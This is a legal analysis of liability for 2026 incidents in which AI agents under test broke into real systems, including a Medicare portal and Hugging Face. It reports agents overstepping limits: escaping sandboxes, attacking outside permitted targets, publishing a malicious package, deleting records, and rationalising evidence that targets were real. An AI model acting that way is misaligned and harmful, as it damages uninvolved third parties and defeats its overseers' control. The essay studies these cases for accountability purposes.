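In one incident, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. A third model attacked an unrelated company but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

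Anthropic first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had apparently believed that everything was simulated. In September it largely withdrew that assessment. Researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the package, from various points in the record, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model's behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

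Jamaica Gleaner's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during testing for a similar break-in at another company, and that Google had made a similar disclosure by late September. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the model had internet access by design while its safeguards were off, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model took 17 unsanctioned actions, AAP reports.

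### The Australian Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, and nobody had asked it to attack anything. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards that public models typically have. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

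OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing old test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks later, and The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports the company's apology.

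The delay angered the Australian government, but it has little bearing on guilt for the break-in itself, because knowledge OpenAI gained in August cannot make access in June intentional. The delay would matter only if the law required companies to report such incidents.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, section 1030 of the federal criminal code. The table applies its most relevant clauses to the people at OpenAI who ran the July test.

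| Clause | Required state of mind | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2): obtaining information | Intentional access without authorization | The agents obtained information, but nobody intended the access |
| (a)(4): computer fraud | Knowing access with intent to defraud | Nobody at OpenAI knew of the access or meant to defraud anyone |
| (a)(5)(A): sending harmful code | Knowing transmission and intentional damage | Nobody intended damage |
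| (a)(5)(B): reckless damage | Intentional access, recklessness about damage | Recklessness is arguable, but nobody intended the access |
| (a)(5)(C): damage and loss | Intentional access only | Nobody intended the access |

The conduct elements are easier to prove. The act covers almost any computer connected to the internet, including a foreign one if its use affects American commerce or communications, so even the Medicare portal might qualify. At Hugging Face, the agents used other people's credentials and unknown security flaws, which is plainly access without authorization. Authorization is less clear in the case of a second victim. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* reports that a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs had left open a service that let anyone on the internet run code. OpenAI could argue that using an open service is not unauthorized,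 though OpenAI itself reported that the agent exploited a flaw to take control.

"Damage" means impairing data or a system, so it is doubtful whether copying files counts. Deleting records would count, and one of the Claude models did that at the company it attacked.

The difficulty is the word "intentionally", which Congress put into the act in 1986 in place of "knowingly". The Senate committee's report explained that the access had to be the person's conscious objective, which corresponds to purpose, the highest of the four levels of fault in the *Model Penal Code*. According to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), the Justice Department also tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. On 11 July nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents were inside Hugging Face.

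Criminal law sometimes transfers an intention from one victim to another, as when someone shoots at one person and hits a bystander. A prosecutor might argue that the same rule covers OpenAI, because it did intend its agents to break into something. But shooting at the first person was already a crime. OpenAI could lawfully let its agents attack targets in its own test, so it had no criminal intention to transfer.

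### The Morris worm

The closest precedent is *United States v Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers by exploiting security flaws. He wanted to show how weak the security was, and had designed it to use little of each computer's capacity. But he misjudged how fast the program would copy itself, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed.

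Morris argued that he was innocent because he had not meant to cause damage. The appeals court upheld his conviction. It held that the act, as then written, required the prosecutor to prove that he intended the unauthorized access but not that he intended the damage.

The case helps prosecutors because Morris was convicted even though he did not direct the program after its release and could not have named most of the computers it would enter. If an engineer releases an agent to break into other people's systems, it should not matter that the agent picks the victims and the method.

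However, *Morris* favours OpenAI on the crucial question of whether anyone intended the unauthorised access. Morris did not intend the damage, but he wrote his program to enter computers he had no permission to use, and he released it deliberately. At OpenAI, nobody intended the access either. *Morris* would apply only if someone there had released the agents onto the internet so that they could attack outsiders.

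### Turning the safeguards off

In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) think the act may apply anyway, under its recklessness clause, (a)(5)(B). They argue that someone could show reckless disregard of a known risk by running a highly capable model with its safeguards off, giving it the task of exploiting software, and leaving it some connection to the outside world.

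This is a plausible description of recklessness, at least for July, because by then staff had seen agents escape and had let the test continue. A jury would still have to decide how much the people in charge knew about the risk and how unreasonable it was to continue. OpenAI could answer that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about, but that answer gets weaker with each escape that staff had seen.

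But the clause requires both intent and recklessness, and the argument establishes only recklessness. The clause applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without permission and, by doing so, "recklessly causes damage". Switching off safeguards is not access to anyone else's computer, and being reckless about whether an agent will break in is not the same as intending it to. If recklessness about the access were enough, the word "intentionally" would be redundant.

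Cohen and colleagues rely on *Morris* and *Bowen v Porsche Cars* (2021). In *Bowen*, Porsche's remote software update caused unintended damage to a customer's vehicle, and the court found that the customer had adequately alleged intent. But Porsche had sent the update on purpose, so this is another case of deliberate access and accidental damage.

Wilful blindness could also support a conviction. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes three situations. If a user tells an agent to hack, the agent is his tool. If he gives a broad instruction to an agent known to be good at hacking, a court may ask whether the break-in was so foreseeable that he knowingly took part in it, especially if he avoided finding out how the agent worked. If nobody could have anticipated the break-in, intent is very hard to prove, unless the operator ignored warnings or disabled safety controls.

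The Hugging Face case does not clearly fit any of the three. OpenAI told its agents to attack, but only within a boundary. It also missed warnings and reduced safeguards, but there is no sign that it left the monitoring system off to avoid learning about break-ins. Even if wilful blindness applied, it would prove only knowledge, and the clause requires intention.

Victims can also sue under the act, but only over a violation of it, so they too must show intentional access. The civil provision excludes claims for negligent design or manufacture of software. A victim whose complaint is that OpenAI built its models or sandboxes carelessly would do better to sue for negligence under state law.

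One civil case about an AI agent has gone further. Amazon sued Perplexity because its AI-powered browser entered customers' password-protected Amazon accounts to shop for them, and allegedly continued after Amazon withdrew permission. The customers had consented, but the court thought the access was probably still unauthorized and granted a preliminary injunction. By late July 2026, the injunction was on hold during an appeal. Alston & Bird note that the court did not consider whether a human directed each act of access. The court had little need to, because the browser was doing what Perplexity had built it to do.

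### Replacing the agent with an employee

At a Senate hearing in late September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing the words "AI agent" in the reports on OpenAI with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". CyberScoop, which reports the remark, also interviewed Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, who would not bring a charge under the act as it stands.

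Both can be right. Ohm's exercise shows that the conduct was criminal in kind and lacked only an offender. Some of the agents' written reasoning would be damning if an employee had written it. One agent wrote that the agents were attacking a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized", then carried on because the attack might produce the solution. Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

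But changing one word also adds two things that the law requires, an employee's intentions and a way to attribute them to the company through *respondeat superior*. Bailey has to work without either. Diamantis proposes treating a company's programs like its employees, which would turn Ohm's exercise into a rule of law, but no American court has adopted the proposal for this act.

The comparison with an employee also gives different results for different incidents. If Anthropic had told an employee in writing that she was in a simulation with no internet access, and she attacked a real company by mistake, she could say she had never intended unauthorized access. The four runs against the company that shared the fictional target's name are harder to judge. Claude recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An employee who honestly believed that the company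 had agreed to the test might also lack the necessary intent, even if she was careless not to check.

The Mythos 5 incident looks worst. An employee who kept explaining away signs that the internet was real would have trouble persuading a jury that she believed her own explanations. The agent in the Medicare case had no hacking task to misunderstand, and an employee who broke into a government server when asked to research medical spending would have no excuse.

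### Whether a repeat would be knowing

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks the companies can no longer use ignorance as a defence. Kajunju told CyberScoop that only the first organisation could say it did not know its models could do this, and that after several incidents a repeat would be at least knowing conduct. Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), similarly expects the next company to find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the consequences.

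This is persuasive as an argument about recklessness, because any developer that now tests a model's hacking skills knows that the model may get out and attack strangers. But knowledge in the legal sense requires more, usually practical certainty. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. Anyone who repeated the whole programme unchanged could expect another incident, but would not know that a particular run would cause one. The skyscraper builder who knows that some worker will eventually die is in the same position.

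The likelihood of a break-in depends heavily on the conditions of the test. Anthropic later built a simulated test that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Those trials harmed nobody, and the models may behave differently on the real internet. But if a company knowingly ran Mythos 5 in such a test while it was connected to the real internet, the company would have to regard a break-in as highly probable.

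Even that would probably not be enough for the main offences, because a company can expect a break-in without having it as a conscious objective. A jury might still infer a hidden purpose if the company had no good reason for the connection. Kajunju's argument fits the act's fraud clause better, because the access need only be knowing, but that clause also requires an intent to defraud. Kajunju accepts that applying the act to agents could be complicated.

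### British and Australian law

British law has a similar gap. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person is guilty only if he intends to secure access to a program or data and knows that the access is unauthorised. He need not have a particular computer in mind, so someone like Morris would be guilty. Mishcon de Reya conclude that OpenAI's conduct does not appear to meet this test, and that Parliament may have to decide whether recklessly or negligently releasing a dangerous system should be an offence.

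Section 3 covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but only if they know that what they are doing to it is unauthorised. Like the American recklessness clause, it punishes deliberate intruders for accidental damage, not people whose program intrudes by accident. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act would not help, since a senior manager would have to commit the offence first.

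Australia's federal Criminal Code forbids causing unauthorised access to restricted data, but only if the person intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie calls AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". A prosecutor has to prove the state of mind of whoever deployed the agent, which is very difficult when the agent does something its operator did not direct or foresee. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wants Australia to prosecute OpenAI anyway. He says the company could easily have prevented the breach, for instance by disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet.

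Walsh's point is a good argument that OpenAI was careless, but the offence does not cover carelessness. Australia's rule on corporate culture may offer the best chance of a conviction, since it can apply to computer offences, though not to the main financial markets offences. A prosecutor could argue that the employee who launched the agent caused the access, and that a culture of tolerating such behaviour supplied the intention. By the time the agent entered the Medicare portal in June, an internal team had already seen other agents reach the internet without permission, but that would be weak evidence of a culture that tolerated hacking.

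Australia has decided to change the law instead. In November 2026 the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that under one recommendation, officials would consider a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply if an AI model behaves harmfully and its developer "fails to take reasonable steps" to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

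The recommendation is close to Slabe's proposed offence, but that offence would apply only to a company that both developed and deployed the system. The recommendation mentions only development, so a developer might be held responsible for a model that a customer was running, while the customer might not be. It also leaves unclear who would have the burden of proof on whether the steps were reasonable. That would matter in the Medicare case, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence about why the agent lacked the usual safeguards.

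The government also plans a regulator that could impose significant penalties, including on companies that do not report incidents quickly, and intends to introduce legislation in 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the recommendations on reporting and on the new offence are only to consider or explore these ideas. The final offence could therefore look different.

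### How authorities and victims have responded

OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach, according to a Guardian report cited by Bot Mutiny. In September, Albanese had said that an inquiry would consider whether the company could face charges (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). When a journalist asked him in November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

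In June, before the disclosures, President Trump ordered the US attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. The order does not change what makes access illegal. By late September the FBI had not announced any investigation into the companies. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create models in order to commit crimes, Jamaica Gleaner reports. Under that approach, the bureau would not pursue any of these incidents. Attorney General Todd Blanche said more broadly that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law.

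State officials have relied on other laws. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August demanding more information, and Alabama's attorney general then issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. Slabe notes that Alabama used consumer-protection law, which avoids the question of who accessed what. U.S. Senator Josh Hawley has also opened an inquiry.

Hugging Face did not sue and instead partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a statement from Hugging Face's side that there was "no malicious intent". Slabe thinks a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry has commercial reasons to cooperate. If he is right, civil claims may do little to deter such break-ins, even where the victim has a good case.

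European law has a different gap. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and keep their systems secure. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these duties begin when a model goes on the market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was for internal use only.

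### Bills in Congress

The SAFE AI Act is the American proposal that most directly addresses unintended break-ins. According to the AI publication Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

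Under such a rule, Hugging Face would not have to show that anyone intended the break-in, a requirement that protects OpenAI and Anthropic under the 1986 act. The word "unintended" does not settle how much at fault a developer must be to be liable. If liability is strict, Anthropic would have to pay even if it had checked every connection. If liability depends on carelessness, the dispute would be about the earlier escapes at OpenAI and the unchecked connections at Anthropic. Either rule would help victims who want compensation more than it would help prosecutors.

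Two other bills would have less effect on this question. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would require incident reports, transparency reports and independent audits. Slabe says such rules may reveal more about what happened but do not make the conduct wrongful. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to Transformer. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's victims happened during internal tests, and approval at release might come too late to prevent harm from such tests.

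Congress could instead amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover anyone who recklessly causes unauthorized access. Prosecutors would then have a reasonable case against OpenAI for what happened in July, because staff had seen agents escape and the tests continued. The case against Anthropic would be weaker, since it did not know that its test environments had an internet connection and was probably only negligent. In the Medicare case, the result would depend on whether the people who ran the research agent had heard about the escapes that another team saw in May.

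Bailey doubts that an amendment would necessarily help, because laws like this one are supposed to be neutral between technologies. A neutral rule against reckless access would also apply to a security researcher whose scanning program strays into someone else's network. Many people in cybersecurity criticised the act as too broad before 2026, and Bailey had helped write the policy that steers prosecutors away from good-faith researchers. A rule limited to autonomous agents would protect such researchers better, but Congress would have to define an autonomous agent, and the definition might soon be out of date.

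## Proving what was known and dividing responsibility

OpenAI published much of the evidence about what its staff knew before the Hugging Face break-in. Investigators usually have to reconstruct what staff knew from a company's records, then decide which of several companies or employees the evidence counts against.

### What an investigator would collect

At the trading firm, the investigator should first secure a copy of the program as it was when it placed the fake orders. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, points out that an expert needs this copy to change the program's inputs and see how its decisions change. If the program keeps learning, a copy made six months later may behave differently.

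The stated objective distinguishes version A from the others, but earlier drafts of that objective can be better evidence of what its designers knew. An engineer who deleted a penalty for cancelled orders because it reduced profits would struggle to claim that she had never thought about cancelled orders.

Training and test records show what people could have found out. The 98% cancellation rate in a file on the firm's server proves that a check would have revealed the problem, but it proves knowledge only if someone opened the file and understood it. The investigator therefore also needs access logs, and messages from around the same date.

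Warnings inside the firm are better evidence of awareness because they usually have a named recipient and a date, but they may not reach the decision-maker, as with the agents' message board at OpenAI. Earlier incidents involving the same program are also strong evidence, whereas incidents at other companies mainly show what a careful firm should have known.

Much of this evidence can be used without understanding how the program works. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (Cofone, 2026) describes nH Predict, a tool that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed a refusal of cover won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. Patients with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so their success rate does not prove that nine in ten refusals were wrong,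 but it would still have given managers a good reason to investigate. In March 2026 a federal court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents about its internal AI review board.

### The program's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may leave out what actually produced the act. That caution applies even to a remark that looks like a confession, such as the one by one of OpenAI's agents that its attack was "arguably unauthorized."

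Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions the hint when it uses it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed using the hint less than 20% of the time. An investigator therefore can't rule out that a model was pursuing a harmful strategy just because its log shows no sign of one.

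A model's written reasoning is more reliable for some tasks than others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well, but that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A break-in with many steps that depend on one another probably needs written planning more than a single yes-or-no choice does.

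An expert can test whether the reasoning in a particular log affected the model's answer by altering that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer changes when the reasoning does, the reasoning probably influenced it. How often this happens depends on the model and the task, so results from one case may not apply to another.

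Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a model's explanation has "no necessary connection with the truth". This is a good reason not to rely on an explanation requested after the event, but a weaker reason to distrust reasoning that the model wrote beforehand and demonstrably used. The trading program writes no reasoning. When a program does, even faithful reasoning is evidence about the program, and it shows what employees knew only if they read it or a monitoring tool alerted them to it.

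### Bathaee's argument about opaque programs

Bathaee thinks that opacity defeats most legal tests of intent and causation. He imagines a designer who tells a neural network to trade shares profitably and gives it access to market data, news and a Twitter account. The network learns to place and withdraw orders, and to retweet news articles, some of them false, before and after trades. One share price crashes, the program profits, and investors sue for fraud. The designer can truthfully say that he asked only for profit and never expected the retweets.

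Bathaee argues that a program's conduct may provide no evidence of its designer's intent. Legal tests that depend on the reasons for a decision also fail if nobody can extract the program's reasons. Because American courts often require plausible allegations of intent at the start of a lawsuit, the case may end before an expert can examine the program.

Causation raises a similar problem. A defendant is normally liable only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, and Bathaee argues that if even the creator could not foresee what a program would do, a reasonable person could not either. Opacity can also hurt victims who use AI themselves. If an investment fund's program bought shares in a dishonest company, the fund may be unable to show that the company's false statements influenced the purchase.

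He does not want to solve this with detailed transparency rules or general strict liability, which he thinks would favour large companies over new ones. He proposes a sliding scale instead:

| | People supervise the program closely | The program acts largely alone |
|---|---|---|
| People can understand its decisions | Ordinary tests of intent and causation | Liability for carelessness, as when an employer supervises an employee badly |
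| Its decisions are opaque | Relying on it without understanding it counts as evidence about the user's intent | The creator or user bears the risks of its opacity |

The trading program belongs in the bottom right cell. A court would ask whether it was reasonable to deploy such a program, and the firm could be liable in version D for a pattern nobody could have anticipated. That may be fair for deciding who should pay. But Bathaee would also relax tests of specific intent to accept proof of negligence, without clearly separating civil claims from crimes. In a criminal court, this would allow an engineer who was only careless to be convicted of deliberate manipulation.

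Later writers mostly dispute his starting point. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, argues that opacity results from choices. An engineer designing a coffee machine specifies water and beans as inputs but not where they come from. AI developers similarly specify a measure of success but not how the program reaches it, because complex models perform better than ones people can follow. Abungu concludes that developers should not benefit from unpredictability they created.

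This is a good reason for developers to bear more of the risk, but it does not show that they foresaw a particular harm. For some tasks, no simple model would work, so the developer's choice may have been whether to build the system at all.

Cofone distinguishes technical complexity from deliberate secrecy and from a lack of expertise among the people affected. Only technical complexity prevents the company from understanding its own system, and even then its engineers can report error rates and test results. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, also rejects the view that software is inherently impossible to understand. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, thinks the main difficulty is that so many people contribute to the harm.

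Bathaee's own examples also suggest that more can be proved than he concludes. In a footnote, he accepts that a trader whose program frequently places and cancels orders may suspect spoofing, and may be wilfully blind if he then fails to monitor or limit the program. An opaque program's behaviour can often be tested even when its mechanism is hard to explain. An expert with a snapshot of the program could run the counterfactual test of its aims without knowing how its network stores the strategy.

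### Causation and the description of the harm

To prove *factual causation*, a victim normally has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's wrongful act or omission. In version C the firm carelessly skipped an inspection. If it had checked the order records, it would have found the pattern and could have dropped the program, so the omission caused the loss. In version D even a firm that tested nothing has a defence on causation, because no test would have revealed the pattern. A victim would have to argue that launching the program was itself careless.

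Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects opacity to make some of these comparisons hard to prove, though it does not think the difficulty is necessarily unique to AI. English law sometimes relaxes the test. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker became ill after breathing silica dust, only some of which was in the air because of his employer's fault. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust it was at fault for had materially contributed to the disease. The Taskforce's final statement discusses this principle, according to Shoosmiths' *New tech old law*. The principle might help if two firms' programs had together moved a price and nobody could separate their effects.

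A defendant may also argue that the program's own decision broke the chain of causation. The Taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for what a system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The outcome then depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of act.

For the Hugging Face break-in, one could describe the harm in at least three ways:

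- Some rule-breaking: OpenAI's staff had seen this by late May. But an agent that ignores a word limit also breaks a rule, so foreseeing this much says little about the danger to outsiders.
- An attack on someone else's computers: this was foreseeable by July, since staff had seen agents that were trained to attack software escape onto the internet.
- A break-in at Hugging Face in search of test answers: there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI expected this.

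American courts usually work at something like the middle level when they decide whether a defendant was careless. Abungu repeats an example in which two equally drunk people drive home, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. They were equally careless because they created the same range of dangers. To decide whether the defendant should answer for a particular injury, a court then asks whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk.

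Courts differ more over whether the defendant owed the victim a duty. In *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard dislodged a passenger's package, which turned out to contain fireworks and exploded, injuring a woman some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty, but most states still do, and many of them look closely at the particular injury.

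Abungu wants courts to accept at this first stage that autonomous agents may injure people through malfunction, misuse or goals that conflict with what people want. Juries would still consider the details when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help Hugging Face or the traders.

*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* proposes tying liability to the reason a system failed, which would require developers to record where the parts of their workflows came from. These records would help if the failure came from a bad dataset, but less so if a search found a harmful strategy even though every input was sound.

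In a criminal case, the definition of the offence determines how specifically the defendant must have foreseen the harm. If Congress made it a crime to cause unauthorised access recklessly, a prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant was aware of a risk of unauthorised access. Knowing that agents sometimes break rules would not be enough, but the defendant would not need to have foreseen who the victim would be.

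### Why a firm may prefer not to look

Testing can show a firm that its program is doing something illegal. Suppose a law punishes only people who know that their program manipulates the market. If a trading firm inspects its most profitable program, it finds fake orders about 1 time in 11. When it does, it must give up $0.27m a month or commit the offence. An honest firm therefore loses about $25,000 a month on average by inspecting, plus the cost of the inspection, and loses nothing if it doesn't inspect.

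If the law also punishes carelessness, the firm can do better by inspecting, as long as inspection is cheap. If a regulator has a 10% chance each month of discovering the pattern, a penalty above $2.7m for failing to look would cost the firm more on average than the manipulation earns.

A lawsuit against Meta over teenagers' mental health concerns a similar incentive. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C. found that Meta's lawyers had advised its researchers to "block" or "limit" their research to reduce the company's liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. She ruled that lawyer-client confidentiality did not protect the communications, because she found probable cause to think Meta had sought the advice to obscure its liability or commit fraud. Meta disagreed and said it had not deleted or destroyed any findings, according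 to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

The appeals court refused to intervene in July 2026, finding no "clear and indisputable error," according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had filed a brief asking the court to reverse the ruling. But in January a federal judge in California had declined to apply the same exception to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). Companies therefore can't be sure whether a court will later see such advice.

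Wilful blindness addresses only part of the problem, because it does not cover a firm where nobody had a particular suspicion when it decided never to run tests. If anything, the doctrine gives such a firm a reason to avoid the first hint of trouble.

A duty to test removes the option of staying ignorant, because a firm that doesn't test breaks the law whatever the test would have found. But the firm can still run only the required test. A duty to report results may discourage further testing, since any additional test could produce something the firm has to disclose. Legislators could reduce this problem by giving firms a short period to stop the conduct, report it and compensate victims before the result counts against them as proof of knowledge. The protection should not cover profits that a firm continues to earn from the conduct after the test.

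Cohen and colleagues report that Anthropic found the Claude break-ins by reviewing its own records, and that two of the three organisations in its first disclosure had not noticed them. If Anthropic had decided it was safer not to look, those two organisations might never have known.

A third approach gives firms credit for documented precautions. Cohen and colleagues advise companies that reduce safety controls for a test to record their risk assessment, their containment measures and who approved the decision. They think such a record can be an effective defence to a claim of recklessness.

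The record can also help the prosecutor. A risk assessment proves that the company knew of the risk, so it protects the company only if the precautions were reasonable and staff followed them. A memo that identifies a danger and approves the test without addressing that danger would be worse for the company than no memo. For credit to encourage testing, courts would also have to treat missing records as suspicious. Otherwise, a careless firm could still do better by writing nothing down.

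### Dividing responsibility along the supply chain

Suppose the trading firm did not build its program but rented it from a supplier for 20% of the profits. The supplier is the developer, the firm is the deployer, and a trader at the firm is the user, who starts the program each morning and sets its daily limits. Three questions help to separate their roles:

| | Supplier | Trading firm | Trader |
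|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the objective? | Trained the program to maximise profit | Chose a program trained for profit | Set only daily limits |
| Who could have detected the fake orders? | Could have found them in its tests | Could have found them in its live order records | Saw only the daily profit |
| Who gained from the extra $0.27m a month? | $54,000 | $216,000 | Perhaps a larger bonus |

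The answers matter to different kinds of liability. Setting the objective is relevant to purpose, especially if someone wrote it to reward fake orders. Being able to detect those orders is relevant to carelessness. Profiting from them is a reason to hand back the money but does not prove fault. In version C, both companies look careless and should lose their gains. The trader did nothing wrong if nobody gave him access to the order records.

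The division of responsibility depends on what each party tells the others. If the supplier's engineer saw the fake orders in testing, understood them and concealed them, the supplier has the guilty knowledge and the firm may be its unwitting instrument. If the supplier warned the firm and the firm carried on, the firm's position is much worse, though the warning might not excuse a supplier that kept taking its 20%.

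The problem may also have been one that no single party could have found before launch. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know their models' weaknesses and users know how they will use the models, but neither has the other's knowledge. Some risks appear only when components from different companies interact. The supplier might have tested its program with orders too small to move the price, and the firm might then have connected it to an account that allowed large ones. Each choice would have looked harmless on its own. After launch, however, the firm could have found the pattern in its order records within days.

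According to Freshfields, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability between companies in an AI supply chain. The supplier's contract might make the firm responsible for monitoring and require it to reimburse any damages the supplier has to pay. But the other traders never signed that contract, so it cannot take away their claims. Neither company can transfer criminal guilt to the other by agreement.

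Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does alone. This view applies better to an agent that chooses its own methods than to a program whose user approves each trade. The Law Commission adds a complication from medicine, where a hospital can stop using a diagnostic system at once but may have had little control over its design, while a company that prepared the training data may have shaped the system without ever dealing with a patient.

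### The responsibility gap and the nearest human

Some philosophers think that dividing responsibility will sometimes leave part of it with nobody. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that the maker or operator of a learning machine is in principle "not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour", as Mukherjee and Chang quote him. Since people are normally responsible only for what they can foresee and control, he concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a *responsibility gap*.

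John Danaher described a related problem in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). When someone suffers serious harm, people look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. A robot is not a suitable target, and perhaps no human deserves punishment either. The desire to punish remains, and Danaher warned that it could lead people to find a scapegoat.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp replied in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023) that there are no responsibility gaps. They argued that some harms are nobody's fault, and that the blame for others belongs to designers, manufacturers or regulators who allowed a machine to operate at an unacceptable level of risk. On this view, these people need not have predicted what the machine would do, because they are answerable for accepting the risk that it would do something harmful.

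This answer is convincing in version C, where the firm could have reduced a known kind of risk at little cost. In version D, the firm accepted only the general risk that comes with any learning program. If taking that risk was reasonable, nobody deserves punishment, and the remaining problem is how to compensate the traders. Danaher's worry remains, because a public that wants someone to blame may not accept that nobody deserves blame.

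The person closest to the machine is often the easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the company that built the system.

After the Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, so she bore some blame. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the company supervised its drivers poorly. Vasquez had no part in designing the software or deciding to test it on public roads.

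When a person supervises a program, Bathaee's sliding scale places most of the responsibility for a decision on that person. This could encourage companies to appoint supervisors who have too little time or information to disagree with the program. At UnitedHealth's subsidiary, managers reportedly set a target for staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of nH Predict's forecasts. An investigator who looked only at who signed a refusal of coverage would blame an employee with little freedom to decide otherwise. The employee performance records that the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce may show how much freedom staff had.
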